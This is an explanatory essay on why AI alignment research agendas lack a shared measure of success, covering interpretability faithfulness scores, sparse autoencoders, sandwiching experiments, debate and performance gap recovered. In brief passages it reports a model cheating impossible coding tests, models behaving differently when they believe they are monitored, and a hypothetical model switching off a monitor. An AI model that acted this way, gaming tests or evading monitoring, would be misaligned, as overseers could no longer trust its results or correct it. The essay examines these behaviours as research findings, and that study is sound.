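# Incommensurable success criteria across alignment research agendas

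## Four kinds of result and the lack of a common measure

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. The work is divided into several research agendas, and researchers within each one share a picture of the alignment problem, a set of methods and a standard of success. The standards differ between agendas, and the field has no accepted rule for converting one into another. Philosophers call things without a common unit of measurement incommensurable.

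Suppose four teams publish in the same month. The results below are invented, but each takes a form typical of its research agenda.

- An interpretability team explains how a language model carries out one task. The explanation gets a faithfulness score of 0.8, where 1 would mean that it fully reproduces what the model does on that task.
- An oversight team asks non-experts to judge an AI's answers to hard questions. Unaided, they judge 60% of the answers correctly; experts manage 90%. With the team's method the non-experts reach 75%, so the method recovers half of the gap.
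- A theorist proves that an idealised agent, with unlimited computing power and a fixed set of axioms governing its choices, will never resist an operator who switches it off.
- A red team attacks a model 1,000 times, and the model withstands every attack.

The numbers don't show which of these four results is the most progress. The 0.8 and the one half are fractions of different things, the theorem has no number, and the perfect record depends on which attacks the red team thought to try. Asking the researchers doesn't settle the question either. An interpretability researcher can complain that 1,000 failed attacks don't explain why they failed. A red-teamer can answer that the interpretability researcher's explanation misses part of the model's behaviour, which an attacker might exploit. The theorist can object that the other teams studied models that will soon be obsolete, and those teams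 can object that nobody will ever build the theorist's agent. These complaints are all fair, but each assumes the complainer's own standard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so any talk of work at the level of the top experts raises the question of who picks the experts.

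### The four agendas

Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network for the mechanisms that produce its behaviour. A modern network learns from data rather than from hand-written rules, so even its developers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. An explanation in this agenda is a claim about mechanism, and the faithfulness score measures how closely the claimed mechanism reproduces what the network does.

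Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. Carlsmith lists several, including splitting a hard evaluation into smaller tasks and having two AIs debate a question before a human judge. Researchers test such a method by measuring how far it raises weak judges' performance towards a strong ceiling.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goals, beliefs and agency are, and on what can be proved about agents. Researchers want conclusions that hold for a class of agents, including ones nobody has built yet. Success is a definition that captures the right idea, or a theorem.

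Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or targeted behaviours on which the system fails. The rate is zero in the invented case.

### A target that nobody can observe in advance

People in all four agendas care about whether an advanced system acts safely in situations where it could do serious harm. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that nobody can measure this directly because a developer cannot safely put the system into such a situation and watch what it does. Researchers therefore measure proxies, which are observable stand-ins for that property. The paper's examples include honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal states, and experiments on model organisms,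 which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Someone then has to judge how much a proxy result indicates about whether the system would act safely in those situations.

Work on making AI more capable differs in this respect. A team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. The benchmark usually measures something close to what the team wants.

Time is a further obstacle. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's alignment team describes how hard it is to find concrete work to do now when the worlds where it would matter will look radically different from today's.

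In practice, a proxy can differ from its target. At a meeting described in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported that models comply with instructions at different rates depending on whether they believe someone is monitoring them, and that the difference widens as the stated chance of monitoring rises. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently elsewhere. FAR.AI's own red team gave another example at the meeting. It now rarely breaks the leading proprietary models from end to end, but it often finds that all but one of a model's safeguards have failed. The attack success rate can be zero whether a model has five working safeguards or only one.

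Other sciences also use proxies and make mistakes with them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous ether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up after further experiments and a new theory. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to argue that science has relied on repeated trial to correct errors of judgement, and that alignment lacks a safe way to do the same, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. This seems right for the worst outcomes, but developers do see lesser failures. For instance, when given coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. But that result concerns a weaker system with little at stake, and researchers still have to argue about what carries over to stronger systems with more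 at stake.

### Kuhn on standards and shared values

If every agenda measures a proxy, the history of science gives some reason to expect trouble in ranking the proxies by how well they track the target. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a paradigm, the framework within which a scientific community works, supplies the community's standards as well as its theories. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it gave no cause for the attraction between bodies, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes thought any theory of motion had to explain. Physicists stopped asking for a cause once they had accepted Newton's theory, though general relativity later gave an answer. Similarly, the phlogiston theory, which held that combustible materials give off a substance when they burn, could explain why metals are so much alike. When Lavoisier's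 theory replaced it, chemists gave up both that explanation and the question.

So counting solved problems could not decide between the schools, because they disagreed about which problems should count. Each school did fairly well by the criteria it had set for itself and fell short on some of its opponent's. Neither school's methods could answer the remaining question, which Kuhn put as "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?"

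This fits the quarrel among the four teams fairly well, but Kuhn was mostly describing one paradigm replacing another in a mature science. Alignment agendas run side by side, and nobody has to give up red-teaming to take up interpretability. Kuhn's account of immature science is closer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises it, competing schools with different procedures find collective progress hard until one of them solves a shared problem so impressively that the others adopt the solution as a model. The entry also separates three strands in Kuhn's idea: differences in standards of evaluation, in what scientists observe, and in what their words mean. The first matters most here, because a red-teamer and a theorist can understand each other's results yet disagree about what an attack record or a theorem is worth.

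Kuhn thought that scientists do share some standards, and his later essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* names five. A good theory is accurate, in that its consequences agree with observation. It is consistent, internally and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, reaching beyond the facts it was designed to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated. Finally, it is fruitful, leading to new findings.

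Each of these values is imprecise and they can conflict, so they guide a choice without dictating it. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because a moving earth contradicted the accepted account of why stones fall. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the motions, while Ptolemy needed two. Two astronomers could hold all five values and still choose differently without either making a mistake.

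The same thing can happen with the four invented results. Someone who cares most about scope will prefer the theorem, which covers every agent that meets its axioms, while someone who cares most about accuracy will prefer the 1,000 attacks, which were carried out on a real model. Whether any fixed formula could merge such values into one ranking is a separate question. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* recounts that the philosopher Samir Okasha drew a pessimistic conclusion about it from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

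### Incommensurable is not the same as incomparable

The lack of a common measure does not imply that the four results cannot be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn said repeatedly that incommensurability neither means nor implies incomparability. Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* defines two items as incommensurable when no cardinal unit can represent the value of both. A cardinal unit measures how much better one thing is than another, as degrees measure how much hotter one thing is than another. Two items are incomparable when no comparative relation holds between them, so that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

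Incomparable things must also be incommensurable, since a shared unit would provide a comparison, but incommensurable things may still be comparable. In Chang's example, no unit measures the value of both buying a new car and giving the money to Oxfam, yet giving the money away may well be morally better. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), Chang describes two ways to make such a comparison. One is to rank things without specifying how far apart they are, as in a list of priorities. The other is to give a rough range for the difference where a precise figure would be meaningless.

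Chang also insists that a comparison always needs a respect in which the things are being compared, which she calls a covering consideration. Apples, for example, are worse than oranges at preventing scurvy, but not better or worse in no particular respect. Part of the problem with asking which of the four teams has made the most progress is that the question doesn't say towards what. If the question is whether to release this particular model next week, the red team's record is clearly more useful than the theorem. If the question is what to expect from systems that nobody has built, the theorem might be more useful, provided that such systems resemble the agent in the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls things noncomparable when the consideration doesn't apply to them, as with the tastiness of the number four and the colour blue. Attack success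 rate likewise doesn't apply to the theorem, because a theorem can't be attacked with prompts.

People in all four agendas would accept judging a result by how much it raises the chance that an advanced system acts safely. But this is the target again, which nobody can observe in advance. Extreme cases are still easy to compare. Almost any theorist would agree that an explanation that exposed a planned deception in a widely used model is worth more than a theorem about an agent that no real system could resemble. Most research falls between these extremes, where results are hard to compare.

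The lack of a common unit may not be permanent. The original incommensurable pair was the side and the diagonal of a square, which the Pythagoreans could not both express on the only scale of numbers they recognised. Mathematicians later extended the scale, and Chang concludes that this was never a genuine case of incommensurability. The term "incommensurable" describes the measures alignment research has now, and someone may yet find a rule for converting between them.

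### Three ways of evaluating research

Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of evaluating a piece of work, according to the tools available. In the easiest, which he calls "number-go-up", evaluators check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. He includes mathematics here because the methods for checking a proof are strong. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle the matter, so people have to think and argue. His examples outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in physics or biology.

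The three modes do not line up neatly with the four agendas. Each result raises questions that call for different modes.

| Invented result | Number that can improve | Question for normal science | Question for conceptual argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation scoring 0.8 | Faithfulness score | Did the experiment isolate the mechanism? | Would this kind of explanation reveal a dangerous mechanism? |
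| Half the gap recovered | Share of the gap | Does the gain recur with other judges and questions? | Will it carry over to work that no expert can mark? |
| Theorem about an idealised agent | None | Is the proof correct? | Will any real system resemble the agent? |
| 1,000 attacks withstood | Attack success rate | Did the team try strong and varied attacks? | Will the model act the same way when the stakes are real? |

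The theorem's answer is the most secure in the normal-science column and perhaps the least secure in the last column. The other three agendas look more alike, since each has a number, some ordinary experimental questions and an argument about distant conditions. In every row, the link to the target lies in the last column, where human judgement has its weakest track record, according to Carlsmith.

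He offers the scheme as a simplification, and the boundaries between categories shift over time. The first proposals for scalable oversight, such as Geoffrey Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper "AI safety via debate", were conceptual when they appeared because researchers had no model capable enough to test them on properly. As models improved, parts of the agenda became experimental. Researchers also disagree about how much conceptual work matters. Carlsmith reports meeting people who think it is basically the only kind of alignment research that counts, and others who think it is irrelevant. A reader's view on this will strongly influence how they rank the theorem.

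### What depends on comparison

Funders and research managers have to choose between agendas even without a common measure, because money spent on theory cannot also go to red-teaming. Bowkis and colleagues class steering a body of research, which includes dividing resources among its directions, as a task that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The problem would grow if AI systems took over more of the research, as in the plans the paper examines, because people would then have far more research to evaluate.

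Deciding when to stop funding an agenda is harder than choosing which one to fund, because researchers who set their own standard can keep meeting it. If the interpretability team raises its score from 0.8 to 0.85 next year, it will have improved by its own measure, even if its work has no bearing on whether advanced systems are safe. Only a comparison with something outside the agenda would show that the money should go elsewhere.

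At the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI urged researchers to build metrics that would show whether safety work is keeping pace with AI capabilities, since the field as a whole currently has almost no way to tell. Adding up results does not help much, even within one agenda, because errors in separate results may share a cause.

The field may not need a single unit. At the same meeting, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton pointed out that aviation and nuclear engineers certify a system on several dimensions at once, never on one accuracy figure, and do not have to convert one dimension into another. He proposed four dimensions for AI agents: consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. This kind of certification requires agreement on which dimensions count and what level is sufficient on each, and alignment researchers have not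 reached that agreement.

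## Faithfulness scores in interpretability

The interpretability team in the invented example reported a faithfulness score of 0.8. To calculate such a score, researchers choose one narrow behaviour and propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they think produces the behaviour. They then disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

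### Calculating the score

One measurement of faithfulness uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary".

1. Choose a number that measures the behaviour. Researchers often use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word, and here the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
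2. Run the full model on many sentences of this kind and take the average.
3. Disable every part outside the proposed circuit, run the same sentences and take the average again.
4. Disable all the parts, including the circuit, to get a baseline.

The score is the share of the distance from the baseline to the full model that the circuit covers:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

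*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the disabled network's logit difference from both the circuit's and the full model's, then divides the first result by the second, so that a score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the disabled network and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. If the logit difference averages 4.0 for the full model, 1.0 for the disabled network and 3.4 for the circuit alone, the score is 2.4 divided by 3.0, or 0.8.

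To disable a part, researchers have to replace its output with something else, because later parts take that output as their input. They might use zeros, the part's average output over a set of other sentences, or its output on one different sentence. Suppose the 0.8 came from using averages, and a second team repeats the test with zeros. The baseline might fall to 0 and the circuit to 2.5, while the full model stays at 4.0 because nothing in it is disabled. The same circuit would then score 2.5 divided by 4.0, or 0.625.

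### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, identifies the indirect object of such sentences. The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads, components that move information between word positions. In this account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the full model's performance (a simple ratio, with no baseline subtracted).

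Wang and colleagues didn't think faithfulness was enough, because when they disabled all the main heads that copy the name to the output, other heads that normally did little copying took over, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do a job, a circuit containing only one of them can look perfectly faithful.

They therefore added two more criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts the model uses for the task. To test this, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts, so removing any head should change performance, at least once certain other heads are gone.

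The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. Removing heads at random, or one functional group at a time, had similar effects on the circuit and the model. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the whole effect they were trying to explain. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the model's preference for the right answer. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the faithfulness score alone gave no reason to prefer the more detailed explanation.

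The study also included a small test of usefulness. Since the circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which both names appear twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. They used the explanation to predict this failure, but they admit that someone could have found these examples without it.

### One circuit, many scores

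Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit while varying the procedure. They identified six choices in the procedure, including what replaces a disabled part and whether to disable whole components or only the connections between them. No two of seven earlier studies had made the same six choices. The circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on the procedure. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The procedure that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%.

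The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Even with the procedure held fixed, the score varied widely between sentences, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single right procedure. Replacing a part with zeros removes all the information it carries, including that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Replacing the part with an average over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. They confirmed this on a tiny model whose algorithm they knew in advance, where one connection belonged to the correct circuit under zeros but not under the alternative. On this view, the 0.8 and the 0.625 in the worked example are both correct, because the two teams asked slightly different questions.

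Other circuits have equally awkward scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Google Gemma model. Wording can also change the score. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that an automatic method found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with a third person. That circuit was a poor explanation to begin with, so the drop is weak evidence about better ones. A more basic worry is that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) notes this possibility, citing other recent work.

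### A benchmark for finding circuits

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to settle some of these choices in advance. Its four tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Everyone who submits a method uses the same sentences and the same altered versions of them. When part of a model is disabled, its output is replaced with the output it gives on the altered sentence. The models are GPT-2 small, three newer language models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

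"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" reports that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two purposes. Some were looking for the parts of a model that help it do a task, while others wanted every part that affects the result, including those that make it worse. MIB has a measure for each purpose. Both measures use a plot of faithfulness against circuit size, for circuits of ten sizes ranging from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The measure for helpful parts is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The measure for all parts that affect the result is the area between the curve and the line at 1, where 0 is best. On this second measure, random circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small scored 0.75, and several good methods scored 0.03. On the harder set of science questions, the best method scored 0.18.

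Methods differ, and they are improving. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition run on MIB did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out parts whose effects were unstable.

MIB wasn't built to test whether a better score means a more useful method. Mueller and colleagues say it will mainly help people see which methods are best in general, "regardless of downstream application". The model with the known circuit can, however, be used to check whether a method finds the right parts. The most exact method tested, which disables connections one at a time, had the best faithfulness score for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. In the model with the known circuit, it ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, worse than the 44% for a random ranking. This may be because the method is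 slow and the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Still, a good faithfulness score on one model didn't guarantee a correct circuit in another.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers work with features instead of circuits. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the original activity from them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as text in Portuguese. They can then read the features, or strengthen one to steer the model's output.

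The usual internal score measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activity while using few features at a time. One common version has the same form as the faithfulness formula, with the model's prediction error in place of the logit difference. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score predicts results on other measures. They trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures, including how well single features match known concepts and whether removing a few features erases hazardous biology knowledge from a model.

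Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction is not a reliable guide to performance on other measures. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and specific features together, was slightly worse than its rivals at reconstruction but came first on five of the eight measures. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge the eight measures into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary. Researchers evaluating the same tool within a single agenda therefore lack a common unit, just as the four agendas do.

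Some of those eight measures have since turned out to be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), by a co-author of SAEBench, checked six of its tests by following autoencoders through training and by using artificial data where the true features are known. Two of the tests failed. At some settings their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Both were among the five measures on which Matryoshka had come first, so that result now rests on the other three. The remaining tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. When Chanin compared autoencoders that differed only slightly, which is the comparison developers usually need, the tests' rankings had an average correlation of 0.08.

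Comparisons with simpler tools were also discouraging. In a second part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested whether a method could locate a particular concept inside a model, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They copied what the method had identified as the concept from one question into another and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. Averaged over layers in one Gemma model, it did so 77% of the time for a method trained with labels for the concept, 63% for the model's ordinary units, and 51% for sparse-autoencoder features.

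*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a larger scale, using two Gemma models and 500 concepts for each task. The tasks were to detect a concept in a text and to steer the model into including a concept in its answers. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, followed by further training. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the model's average activity on texts with the concept and subtract its average on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

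The way people chose the features may partly explain that result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features using supervised data, and their autoencoders then steered almost as well as AxBench's efficient fine-tuning baseline. This fairly rebuts the claim that the features can't steer. But using supervised data gives up some of the autoencoders' original appeal, which was that they find concepts without labels.

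*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of an internal score with a practical one. The researchers gave ten AI agents, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 concepts each and asked them to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the best one for each concept. One score measured selectivity, or how cleanly the feature separates texts about the concept from similar texts that aren't. Another measured how much more the concept appeared in the model's output when the researchers strengthened the feature. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

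| | Best agent | Features chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 | 57.75 |

The agents nearly matched the experts on selectivity but got little more than half the experts' score on steering. So a feature can track a concept closely without much influencing what the model writes. Selectivity was still some guide to steering, since the six agents with the highest selectivity scores were also the six best at steering, though in a different order. Better agents may simply be better at both. Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often misread their own measurements, which would matter if AI systems came to do much of this research.

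### Practical tasks and the pragmatic turn

In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described a test closer to a practical safety task than steering towards a chosen concept. They compared methods for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. A detector that used a few sparse autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity with labelled examples. If the autoencoders had found the model's real concepts, their detector might have coped better with unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

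*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. Autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods did about as well. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The paper shares authors with the DeepMind study, so the two are not fully independent.

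In reply to the DeepMind post, Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the task didn't test what autoencoders are for, and that even a perfect set of features might not give a better detector than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. The team member had also changed their mind because of several other failed applications and known defects in the features. This seems a reasonable basis for moving staff to other work. It is weaker evidence about interpretability as a whole, especially since a probe also reads the model's internal activity, though Marks wouldn't count a probe as interpretability if nobody examines what it has learned.

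Marks's more important argument concerns cases where nobody can supply the labels that a probe needs. Suppose a model is giving either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the human believes. If the two agree in all the available data, labelled examples cannot separate them, but someone who could inspect the mechanism might be able to. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender without gender labels, though deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes success on harder cases less certain but thinks the argument still holds. Another participant in the discussion added that methods that only look at a model's inputs and outputs can answer many questions about today's models but may not be enough for later ones.

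Both replies are plausible, but current tests can't do much to confirm or refute them. This is a weakness, because researchers who can always say the benefit will come later never have to conclude that the approach isn't working.

The team at Google DeepMind later stopped aiming for a near-complete account of a network and adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach, judging projects by their results on proxy tasks for the problems it expects advanced AI to pose. One such task is to change what a model learns in training without altering the training data or the objective. The team insists on comparing any method for this with the obvious alternative of getting better data. It considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", so it looks for uses that don't need high confidence in an explanation. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's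 *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this style.

Scoring methods on a shared task makes some comparisons much easier. A sparse autoencoder, a probe and a plain prompt can all attempt the same task and be ranked by score, even if they have nothing else in common. But someone still has to choose the task. Success on a proxy task may not carry over to the problem it stands in for, just as an explanation with a high faithfulness score may not be useful. Marks's complaint about harmful-intent detection was about the choice of task, and another score would not resolve it.

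### What a score of 0.8 means for safety

The hypothetical team's score of 0.8 means that its circuit accounts for four-fifths of the measured effect, averaged over the test sentences and using one method of disabling the rest of the model. That is decent evidence that the team has found much of the mechanism for this task. If part of that mechanism detected whether anyone was monitoring the model, the discovery would be important, and it probably still would be if the score were only 0.3.

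A faithfulness score of 0.8 is weak evidence that the model contains nothing dangerous. The dangerous behaviour may be in the part the circuit fails to reproduce, and the size of that part doesn't indicate how much it matters. It could be a bit of grammar, or it could be a rule that changes the model's answer under rare conditions. A higher score wouldn't remove the problem. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and the circuit reproduces everything except the misbehaviour, the circuit's average score could still be above 0.99.

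An explanation with a faithfulness score of 1 could still be incomplete. The test sentences might never trigger some behaviour, just as GPT-2 small's backup heads did little copying until researchers disabled the main ones. The effects of omitted parts can also cancel out, if some push towards the normal answer and others push against it.

For these reasons, an explanation is better suited to showing that something is wrong with a model than to showing that nothing is. The DeepMind team similarly describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model has switched off a monitor, investigators want to know whether it was scheming or confused, and an explanation that covers 80% of that one incident might be enough for them to find out. But no faithfulness score on that incident could establish that the model would never do it again.

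## Sandwiching accuracy in scalable oversight

The oversight team in the invented example helped non-experts improve from 60% to 75% accuracy on questions where experts reach 90%. For this comparison, the team needed questions that were too hard for the non-experts but not for the experts. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's ability on the task lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

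### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set it out in detail and ran a first, simplified version. Their illustration, which they took from Cotra, is medical advice. A large language model has read more medical research than any clinician, but it has also read outdated studies and uninformed posts on social media. A full experiment would go like this:

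1. People without medical training try to get only sound advice out of the model. They may question it or train it further, but they may not ask a clinician or look at the medical literature.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the advice is reliable.
3. Clinicians grade the advice and compare it with what the model produces under their own careful supervision.
4. If the advice falls short, the researchers change the oversight method and start again.

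The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any human. Nobody could then carry out step 3, so the researchers want a method that works the first time without it.

Sandwiching needs tasks on which experts still outperform the model, and these become rarer as models improve. Researchers can partly get around this by handicapping the non-experts, for instance by hiding information from them or giving them too little time.

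### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues made two simplifications. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, while the model had the full text.

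People working with an unreliable model scored higher than either the people or the model alone. On MMLU, people averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model's best score alone was 66%. On QuALITY, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic, and to restart the conversation and ask again when they suspected a mistake.

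The experiment was small, with four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each task who scored too well unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) to plausibly count as a non-expert. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless.

Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their approach was reliable, which is the hard part of step 2. They might have decided poorly, because when their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

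### Debate

Chatting with the model was meant as a simple baseline. A better-known proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this on hard QuALITY questions with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, the paper also tested "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

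| | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The unaided judges saw only the question and the two answers, so some of the improvement must come from learning what was in the story. Comparing debate with consultancy gives a fairer measure of what debate adds, but it still favours debate, because half the time a judge in a consultancy hears only the argument for the wrong answer.

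The researchers generated several arguments at each turn and kept the one another model rated most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. If that result held generally, it would be very good news for debate, because developers already train models to produce answers people approve of. When human judges made mistakes in debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations, so better debaters might help.

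Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters knew more than the judges but didn't necessarily reason better, and that training had inclined the models towards honesty. They also note that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that the judge couldn't check.

### Performance gap recovered

Accuracy figures from different tasks are hard to compare, because 75% is excellent on some tests and poor on others. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, introduced a score that takes the difficulty of the task into account. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model and measured three things:

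- **Weak performance:** how well the small model does after training on correct answers.
- **Weak-to-strong performance:** how well a large model does after training on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
- **Strong ceiling:** how well the large model does after training on correct answers.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the first to the third that the second covers:

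PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A score of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The same formula works for people. The hypothetical oversight team's score is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. If experts got only 80% on the same questions, the team's score would be (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. The method would then look 50% better, even though the non-experts had improved by the same 15 points.

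Real experiments have the same problem. The table applies the formula to the human and AI judges described above.

| Experiment | Unaided | With help | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57.2% | 75.4% | 90.0% | 0.55 |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed QuALITY | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 0.63 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 76% | 92.5% | 0.63 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 88% | 89% | 0.97 |
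| The same human judges, with a perfect ceiling | 60% | 88% | 100% | 0.70 |

The last four rows all show a gain of about 28 points, but the scores run from 0.63 to 0.97. The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from a guess about the ceiling. Khan and colleagues didn't test human experts themselves. They cite 89% from earlier annotators who could read the stories, and they expect the true figure for their own questions to be higher. The 90% ceiling for MMLU is also only an estimate of how a committee of experts would do. The score is less reliable when the gap is small, because if the ceiling were only four points above the baseline, a chance difference of two points would count as half the gap.

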